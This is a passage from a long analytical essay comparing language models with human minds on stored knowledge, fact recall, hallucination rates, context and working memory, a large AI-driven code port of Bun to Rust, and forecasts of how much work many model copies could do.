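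Counting the possible states of synapses gives the amount of information an ideal observer could read with direct access to every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* contrasts this with what a network can store and safely retrieve through its own activity, which is the more relevant quantity for memory. Synapses are also used for seeing and moving, and the brain stores much of its information redundantly. Landauer instead measured what people take in and keep, so his low figure may reflect slow learning more than a lack of space, a possibility that Bostrom raised in the list that AI Impacts reprints. Hunter criticised the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

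A comparison of knowledge should set Landauer's figure against the facts a model can produce when asked. The synapse count is better compared with the raw size of the model's parameters.

### How much a model stores

Nobody can say exactly how much information a model has learned from real text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing biographies for up to 20 million people. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random from lists of known length. A birth date with 67,200 possible values carries 16 bits, and the five details together carry about 47. They trained models only on these biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and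 about 1 bit after 100.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models, the largest of which had about seven million parameters, could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure partly because it covers any memorized data, while they counted only knowledge that a model can use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is therefore the better comparison with Landauer's.

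A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bits each would store two trillion bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person.

| What the estimate counts | Person | Model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Usable knowledge | 10⁹ bits (Landauer) | 2 × 10¹² bits (at 2 bits per parameter) |
| Raw storage | 10¹⁴ bits (one bit per synapse) | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits (at 16 bits per parameter) |

A person still has six times as much raw storage as the model. Comparing the model's knowledge with the person's synapse count would make the person appear to have 50 times as much, which is wrong for the same reason that comparing clock rates led to the wrong conclusion about speed.

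The factor of 2,000 is more of an upper limit than a measurement, because real training data is messier than invented biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would hold only 50 times as much as a person. Marking the useful text with a special label, much as a web address identifies its source, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The comparison is also inexact because Landauer's bits include half-remembered pictures and tunes, while the model's come from exact names and dates. The model still holds far more than a person under any of these assumptions, but how much more is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

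Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested AI models with 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to the very obscure. Across 93 models, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. A model's release date made no detectable difference after controlling for size. By contrast, the reasoning ability that fits into a given number of parameters has doubled about every three and a half months, according to research that Li cites. Better training can thus make a small model reason like an older large one, but the model still needs parameters to store rare facts that it can't infer from others.

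Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, which that scientist's colleagues could do easily. The world's eight billion people know a great deal that rarely or never appears in training data, so a model with broader knowledge than any individual can still know less than people do collectively.

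### Recalling what is stored

Storing a fact, recalling it when asked, and using it on a problem that doesn't mention it are different abilities. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the first two separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text leading up to a fact and checked whether it could complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in four ways without the text, and the model had to answer each version correctly in more than half of its attempts.

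GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11 to 12 percent. They recalled rare facts less reliably than familiar ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3 percent of those it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent for the most-visited fifth.

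These findings seem to contradict Li's, which suggest that models lack space for rare facts, not that they store the facts but can't recall them. The results probably differ because "rare" means something different in each study. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, including its obscure pages, whereas Li's hardest questions concern people and institutions that few documents mention. Large models seem to store nearly all the facts in Wikipedia and a much smaller share of the facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

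Reasoning helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested to recall even simple facts that need no deduction. With reasoning, the models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and a far smaller share of those they had not stored. The researchers compare this to a person who finds a name on the tip of the tongue by thinking of related things. Reasoning takes extra tokens and therefore time, so a model that writes a hundred times faster than inner speech may lose part of that advantage when it has to reason to remember something.

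### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that learns "A is B" may fail to answer "What is B?", a problem known as the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the standard example, in which a model can identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often can't identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still show the effect, though less severely. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 percent when it reversed that order. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine percentage points to two. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise the link between the two names and failed only when they had to supply the missing name.

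Models seem to fail on reversed facts because of the order of words in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models understood that one relation was the inverse of another and still failed on reversed facts. Training on both orders nearly removed the difference between the two directions. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that even when training makes reversal work, the network appears to store the two directions separately rather than as one shared fact. If larger models behave the same way, they use part of their storage to hold the same facts twice.

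### Wrong answers and abstentions

Broad knowledge is less useful if nobody can tell which answers are right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test in which models answer difficult factual questions from memory, on subjects such as law, health and software. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. A score of zero means a model is right as often as it is wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared in November 2025.

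A year later the leading models do much better, even though the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable answered 22 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 10 percent unanswered or partly answered. It therefore gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

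Artificial Analysis calls this last proportion the hallucination rate, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11 percent. Together with the net score, this implies that Carbon answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, and gives no full answer to the rest. It therefore gets fewer questions right than Fable but makes about a quarter as many errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88 percent with 54 percent accuracy, so Google's models have improved substantially.

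A model's hallucination rate means little without its accuracy. In a September 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about invented concepts. The models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on real ones, so they were more cautious in general but not necessarily better at distinguishing what they knew from what they didn't. The phrasing of the question also affected the results, with the core models describing an invented concept 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant and half as often when asked whether it existed.

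### What search tools add

A model with a search tool can look up facts that are too rare or too recent to be in its parameters. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives three models' scores on two sets of questions, one answered from memory and the other with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and 83.8 percent with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. The two sets contain different questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but search seems to help most for models with the weakest recall. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 46 points from memory and 11 with search.

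Search also narrows the knowledge gap between models and people, since a person with an internet connection can reach the same pages. The model's remaining advantages are that it reads faster and knows enough about most subjects to choose good search terms.

Giving a model access to documents doesn't train it to notice when the answer is missing. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 27 models that received retrieved documents with each question. Among the 20 whose sizes are public, larger models answered more questions correctly, but size had no significant connection with how often a model correctly declined to answer. Across all 27 models, release date had no significant connection with correct declining either. These results fit poorly with the improvement on Artificial Analysis' test, although that improvement was in a few leading models answering from memory. Declining may also be harder for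 a model when it has been given a document that looks relevant.

### From knowledge to discovery

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example of a discovery that needs only knowledge. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. Neither group cited the other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small clinical trial three years later found a benefit for some of them. He called such unnoticed links "undiscovered public knowledge".

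A language model's training data includes both kinds of paper and most others in medicine. If broad knowledge were enough to find Swanson links, such models should have produced many by now, but there is no long list of them.

Imperfect recall explains only a small part of the missing discoveries. To connect fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a model has to recall that fish oil thins the blood and then that thick blood is linked to the disease. If the papers mention the disease first, the second step requires recalling the link in reverse. At GPT-5's recall rates for stored facts, and assuming the two steps are independent, a model would complete both about 61 percent of the time without reasoning and 88 percent with it.

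Choosing which facts to combine is the larger difficulty. A million findings make 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. Somebody has to either ask the model about a promising pair or pay for it to check a very large number of them, and then recognise the few results worth a trial. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more hardware than the stored facts require. By the figures in the table above, the ratio of hardware to stored facts is about 100,000 for a person and 8 for a language model. Nobody has shown that the ratio matters, but if Landauer was right, packing facts tightly into parameters could make them harder to combine.

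In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil withdrew the claim, and many commentators treated the episode as an embarrassment for OpenAI.

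GPT-5's discovery of published solutions to problems listed as open is better evidence about what AI systems know than its reputation suggests. The person who kept the list had missed these solutions, partly because an old paper may state a result in different terms from the problem it settles. GPT-5 matched the two with the help of search. This was part of what Swanson did, but GPT-5 did not combine two results into a third that nobody had stated. AI systems have since found new solutions to open problems, but those depend on generating and checking proofs as well as on knowing the literature.

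In September 2026, Anthropic made a more ambitious claim that is harder to assess. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found an unusual arrangement of genes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to one of these genes and a second gene of unknown purpose.

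The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claim concerns the repeats and the second gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

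Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matched its work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He said he had no proof that the finding came from this material, and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and had steered the agents towards them.

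If the agents worked independently, Claude found something real that specialists had needed to look for, and the group's earlier work supports the result but means Claude was not the first to find it. If Mestre's material had reached the model through training, Claude was recalling the result, and if the scientists steered the search, they deserve much of the credit. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened. Even by Anthropic's account, the finding came from hundreds of copies going through raw data, with stored knowledge helping one of them see that a pattern was odd, and not from linking facts that Claude already held in its parameters.

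## How much an AI system can hold in mind at once

A leading AI model can accept a million tokens of text and a person can keep only about four things in mind, but the ratio of these numbers means very little because they are in different units. Researchers who looked inside a model for something closer to human working memory found about six unrelated words active at a time. The best models can now find almost any passage in a text of a million tokens, but models have done much worse when an answer depends on combining many passages.

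### Chunks and human working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. Most adults managed about seven items, whether the list contained digits, letters or words, even though a word carries far more information than a digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a single unit, so someone who can read English remembers "basketball" as one chunk, while someone who can't has to remember ten letters.

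Nelson Cowan argued in a 2001 review that seven is too high, because people raise their scores by grouping items as they listen and silently repeating them. In experiments that prevent both, adults hold about four chunks, consistent with Bostrom's figure of four or five.

Experts get around the limit by forming larger chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. In a 1980 experiment, a student practised repeating digits for 20 months and went from seven to 79. He did this mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, and his span for letters stayed at about six.

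Written notes help in a different way. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to think about only a few digits at a time, because the rest are written down.

### Whether a larger working memory would help

Bostrom expected machines to have larger working memories because their hardware can grow. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he suggested that such minds might "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can only work through with slow calculation. For example, a person can see at once how a price responds to supply and demand, but has to solve equations to learn how twenty prices affect one another. A mind with enough working memory might see those effects just as directly.

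Some early readers of the book objected that paper already gives people as much extra storage as they like. Paper is slow, and a computer can read or overwrite a library's worth of text in seconds, but that is an advantage in speed. The direct grasp that Bostrom described requires a mind to actively combine the items it holds, which extra storage alone doesn't do.

The work of combining items grows faster than the number of items. Going from five items to nine raises the number of pairs to compare from 10 to 36, the number of possible subsets from 32 to 512, and the number of possible orders from 120 to 362,880. One reader suspected that this growth is why human working memory is so small, though nobody has shown that it is. Machines face the same growth. They can compare far more pairs than five items produce, but trying every order of 25 items would take more than 10²⁵ steps.

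### How a language model uses its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network in which each token can draw on all the tokens before it. It does so through a step called attention. The network computes a query for the current token, which is a list of numbers representing what would be relevant to it, and a key for each available token, representing what that token has to offer. It multiplies the query with each key to get a match score *s*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

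*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones. The network then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel, with different queries and keys.

In the standard design, a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons for each set of queries and keys, or 500 billion for a million tokens. A text ten times as long needs 100 times as many. Some newer designs save computation by skipping most of the comparisons, but they may skip one that matters.

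A transformer compares every pair of tokens in its context, so it can combine the information there, unlike a sheet of paper, which only stores it. The computation this takes grows with the square of the context's length. But each comparison involves only two tokens, so a relation among many tokens has to build up through successive layers or through reasoning that the model writes out.

The tokens also share a fixed total weight. Suppose only one token is relevant, and its match score is 10 points higher than the scores of the others, which are all equal. It gets 96 percent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2 percent in a text of a million, where irrelevant tokens get the rest. A network can learn to produce larger differences in score, but this is probably easiest when the question and the relevant passage use the same words.

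### How much is active at one time

A single chunk in human working memory can be a whole formation of chess pieces, while a token is often shorter than a word. The context window also includes everything the model could consult, whereas working memory includes only what a person is holding ready. Someone with *Moby-Dick* open on a desk can consult all 200,000 words of it without holding them in working memory.

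A fairer comparison needs a measure of what a model is using at a given moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for such a measure in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculated how a small change in the internal state would affect the chance of each possible token appearing now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction in the internal state for each token. They counted a concept as active when the internal state pointed strongly in that concept's direction, even if the model never wrote the word. They call the set of such concepts the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation.

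The model uses these concepts in its reasoning. When it completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the concept "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the concept produced the corresponding new answer 70 percent of the time. Suppressing the ten strongest concepts at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative.

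Gurnee and colleagues measured the capacity of this space in two ways. They first counted how many token directions they needed to describe the internal state, stopping when another direction helped no more than a random one. The median was about 25. But several directions can represent one idea, so they also gave the model lists of 80 words and checked after each comma which words were active. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were active somewhere in the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out.

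The result was very different when the listed words came from a single category. After the model had read a few animal words, nearly all 80 on the list were active, including those it had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than recalling 80 separate items. When the list switched to another category, the old words stopped being active within a few items. A familiar category thus resembles a chunk, because many of its words were active together, whereas unrelated words displaced one another.

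The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory of human consciousness that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they compare the 25 active concepts with the three or four slots usually attributed to people. They think 25 is probably too high because many of the concepts overlap, and that a few coherent ideas is a better description. They also note that the model's performance fell moderately when it had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, whereas they expect strong interference between two such tasks in people.

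The six words are not a firm upper limit. The method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the count depends on how strongly a concept must register to be included. A task can also bring in information that would otherwise stay out, such as the number of characters in a line, which entered the J-space only when a question required it. A word that drops out remains in the text, so the model can return to it through attention. These findings all come from a company's study of its own models, and the main model was about a year old by autumn 2026.

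Even so, the study provides no evidence that a million-token window gives a model a working memory thousands of times larger than a person's. Models also seem to benefit from writing things down, as people do. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the active concepts, performance on arithmetic problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps did some of what the J-space would otherwise have had to do.

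### Finding one item and combining many

In the simplest test of a long context, researchers hide one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can succeed by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. In one example, the needle states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to identify the relevant sentence.

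All the tested models got worse as the text grew, and most fell below half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, dropped from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost almost 70 percent of its performance at 32,000 tokens on a set of especially hard questions.

Those models are old, but small models still show the effect. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, fell from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000. Its score on a more ordinary question-answering task fell only from 86.4 to 77 percent. Adjusting how the model encodes the positions of tokens, depending on the question, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000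 tokens to 29.1 percent, though most of the loss at greater lengths remained. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the model's attention goes to the wrong places.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from failing to find the evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens, and requires a model to cite the sentence behind its answer, which helps distinguish missing the evidence from misusing it. The study concludes that the main difficulty is finding the evidence. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer texts reduce performance even when a model retrieves everything it needs. Both can be right if failed retrieval causes most of the loss and length itself causes some more.

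Other tests require a model to handle many items. One contains eight nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and asks for the answer to a particular one. Another, called Graphwalks, fills the context with a list of links between labelled points. The model may have to name every point that links directly to a given one, or start at one point and follow the links for several steps. CodingFleet, a blog that collected scores from several sources in 2026, gives these results at a million tokens:

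| What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden sentence | 96% | not given |
| Pick the right one of eight similar items | 74% | 76% |
| Name every point that links to a given one | 58.5% | 72% |
| Follow links for several steps | 45.4% | about 40% |

The tests differ in scoring as well as difficulty, and the figures are second-hand, so the exact gaps between scores mean little. But both models did worst when they had to follow links from one point to the next. The same blog reports that Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored only 32.2 percent on the test with eight similar items. Both models could accept a million tokens, so context window size doesn't explain the difference.

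Newer models have nearly solved the problem of picking the right item. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on OpenAI's eight-item test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's window as a million tokens, which is where the upper range ends. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

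Better retrieval could also greatly improve multi-step results, because small errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer needs 20 lookups. A model that gets each lookup right 96 percent of the time gets all 20 right only 44 percent of the time. This rises to 82 percent at 99 percent accuracy per lookup, and to 98 percent at 99.9 percent. A low multi-step score therefore doesn't have to come from a separate weakness in reasoning. But even a model that followed links perfectly, one at a time, might not grasp the whole structure at once in the way Bostrom imagined.

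### The port of Bun

Some jobs involve more text than any current window can hold, including the one described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in releasing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that contains such mistakes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's model, an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

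Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. At roughly ten tokens a line, the code was about 5.4 million tokens long, more than five times a million-token window. But the average file had only 370 lines, or about 3,700 tokens. One copy of the model could easily read a whole file and write its translation if it knew the few relevant facts about the rest of the program.

Sumner put those facts in two shared documents. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Copies of Claude then went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and recorded in the second document how long its memory had to last. Other copies checked both documents for errors and conflicts, and Sumner read them too.

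After a trial on three files, the copies translated the rest. One copy wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

None of this code worked at first. Sumner wanted to divide the new program into about 100 separately compiled parts, and Rust doesn't allow them to depend on one another in a circle. Such a circle can run through many files, so a copy working on one file can't see it. Sumner had tried to remove the circles beforehand but had missed some, so he had copies work out where the affected code belonged, write that down, and then move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which he divided among the copies. Once the program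 ran, its existing test suite showed what was still broken. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and 11 days after the start every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He also says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now runs on the new version. Willison supports this by reporting that he found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy.

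No copy needed to hold the whole program in mind, because the guides contained the rules that applied everywhere and the compiler and tests detected many conflicts between parts. Sumner also kept the design of the Zig version, so nobody had to work out how half a million lines should fit together. The copies read a great deal to make up for what they couldn't hold in mind. They used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, about 1,100 times the length of the original code, although much of that was probably error messages, test results and the Rust code itself. They also reread 72 billion tokens that the system had stored from earlier calls. The whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

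Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed by the team. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One occurred because information wasn't carried over between stages. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and a copy of the AI that didn't yet have the correct block size used a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real one. No later stage did, and the limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Any later copy could have read the comment in the code, but the tests didn't detect the problem.

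The port is good evidence that AI systems can change a program much larger than their context window, at least when a working design and a thorough test suite already exist. It is weak evidence about working memory, since human teams also divide large programs into parts that one person can understand. To design a new program of that size, somebody would have to decide how the parts fit together without an earlier version to copy.

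Sumner planned most of the note-keeping in advance, but some newer systems keep notes on their own. OpenAI says that models in long coding sessions used to summarise their work whenever the window filled up, and that each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for details missing from the notes. This makes the full record of a long project available, but the model will search for an old detail only if it recognises that it needs it.

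## What many copies working together can do

A company that has trained a large model can run many copies of it, perhaps more than a million by 2030. How much those copies achieve depends on how they combine their work. In experiments with small teams of agents, extra copies nearly doubled the score on some tasks and more than halved it on others. A thousand copies that vote on one answer may be worth only about ten independent opinions.

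### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once on different parts of the training text. The hardware is still there when training ends and can then run copies that do other work. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, estimated how much work that would be by dividing the computation used in training by the computation needed for one token. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ for each token, so its training budget would pay for

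3.1 × 10²³ / 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

At 500 tokens a minute, the lower estimate of inner speech, that is about 3,400 years of thinking without a break for sleep.

Steinhardt projected that training runs in 2030 would use about 33,000 times as much compute. Under the usual scaling rule, model size and the amount of training text each grow with the square root of compute, or about 180-fold. A model 180 times as large needs about 180 times as much compute per token, so the full 33,000-fold increase would let it process about 180 times as many tokens. GPT-3 was larger than the rule recommends for its training compute, and correcting for that multiplies the number of tokens by another four. The result is 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million, mainly because developers may run short of text, and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

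Steinhardt expected each copy to work at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies would finish 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. The training hardware could do this only if training had taken about 2.4 months, because the two jobs need the same amount of computation. If training took 1.2 years, the longest training time he considered, the work would also take 1.2 years unless the company bought more chips.

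The speed forecast came true early, since the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol already writes about six times as fast as the lower estimate of inner speech. The total work is harder to judge. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the computation used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Reaching 1.8 million years of work would require about 160 trillion training tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which gives about 410,000 years, at the bottom of Steinhardt's range.

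Steinhardt's weakest assumption is that a model generating text at human speed gets as much done as a human. At 500 tokens a minute, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 60 million tokens. The port of Bun used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, or about 100 such years, for a job that Sumner thought would take three engineers one year. Sumner's estimate is a guess and other jobs may use fewer tokens, but a similar ratio elsewhere would shrink the forecast about thirtyfold. Steinhardt called such a model a sped-up worker with unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses, not a sped-up human. He guessed that it could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed correcting.

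Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* compares the forecast with today's workforces. People work about 2,000 hours a year, so doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take around 40 million people. That is more than the world's 30 million or so software engineers and close to the whole labour force of Germany. It is far less than all of humanity's work, but would be an enormous addition to a small field. By Hadshar's count, all the world's AI researchers together do nearly 200 years of work in a day.

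### Pooling what the copies learn

Steinhardt's other headline figure is 2,500 years of learning in a day, roughly what a million copies would learn if each worked at human speed and shared the results. Hadshar estimates that this is about a third of the studying that all the world's PhD students do in a day, though the number of students is a rough guess.

The idea of shared learning comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that thousands of identical copies can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters. Each copy works out from its own data how far to raise or lower every parameter. If copy *i* proposes the changes Δᵢ, the system updates all *n* copies in the same way:

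new parameters = old parameters + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

The copies are then identical again, and the data each one studied has influenced them all. This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. The connections in two people's brains don't match up like this, so people have to teach each other through speech, writing and example. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they synchronize. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human thought, a person would need about 3,000 years to pass on that much.

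The trillion bits are only the size of the message, though, and most of it may contain nothing new. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models had to see each fact about 100 times to store even one bit per parameter. A fact that one user mentions once to one copy will therefore leave little trace, and averaging divides that trace by the number of copies, so pooling works best for things that many copies come across.

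Pooling what the copies learn saves time, but they still need the same amount of data. If the copies average the changes to their weights after a single step, the result is the same as if one copy had processed all the data in that step. Developers already train large models this way, and Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Adding copies eventually stops helping, because their proposed changes already agree so closely that averaging more of them hardly improves accuracy. Steinhardt thought this limit was far off, since developers routinely combine millions of examples in one step.

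A commenter on Hadshar's post doubted that a model would learn as much from a year of experience as a person does. The commenter roughly estimated that by age 30 a person's brain has done about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and added that people learn languages and mathematics from far fewer examples. The commenter thought the comparison with human work was fair if "learning" meant producing knowledge for others, such as scientific papers. Even then, experiments or long chains of thought might slow the copies down.

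Steinhardt imagined ChatGPT learning from every conversation and passing the improvement to all its copies. In the systems that companies have described in detail, agents share notes and files instead, and the parameters stay fixed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan in case its context overflows and receives the other agents' findings as text. Sumner's copies learned the rules of the Bun port from two shared documents. The copies' experience reaches the parameters only if a company later trains a new model on records of such work.

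People can read and correct text, and one copy can use it to pass on a new fact immediately. But every copy that needs the fact has to read it, which takes up part of its context window. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tests an experimental memory for teams of agents against two earlier designs. In the earlier designs, token use grew substantially as experience accumulated, because the system kept adding larger blocks of old notes to the agents' instructions. The new design condenses the notes, and it used fewer tokens with every model and type of task tested.

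### Why a thousand votes may count as ten

Copies can also answer the same question separately and then average their estimates or take a vote. This requires no plan or communication, but it helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

Suppose *n* copies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

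σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

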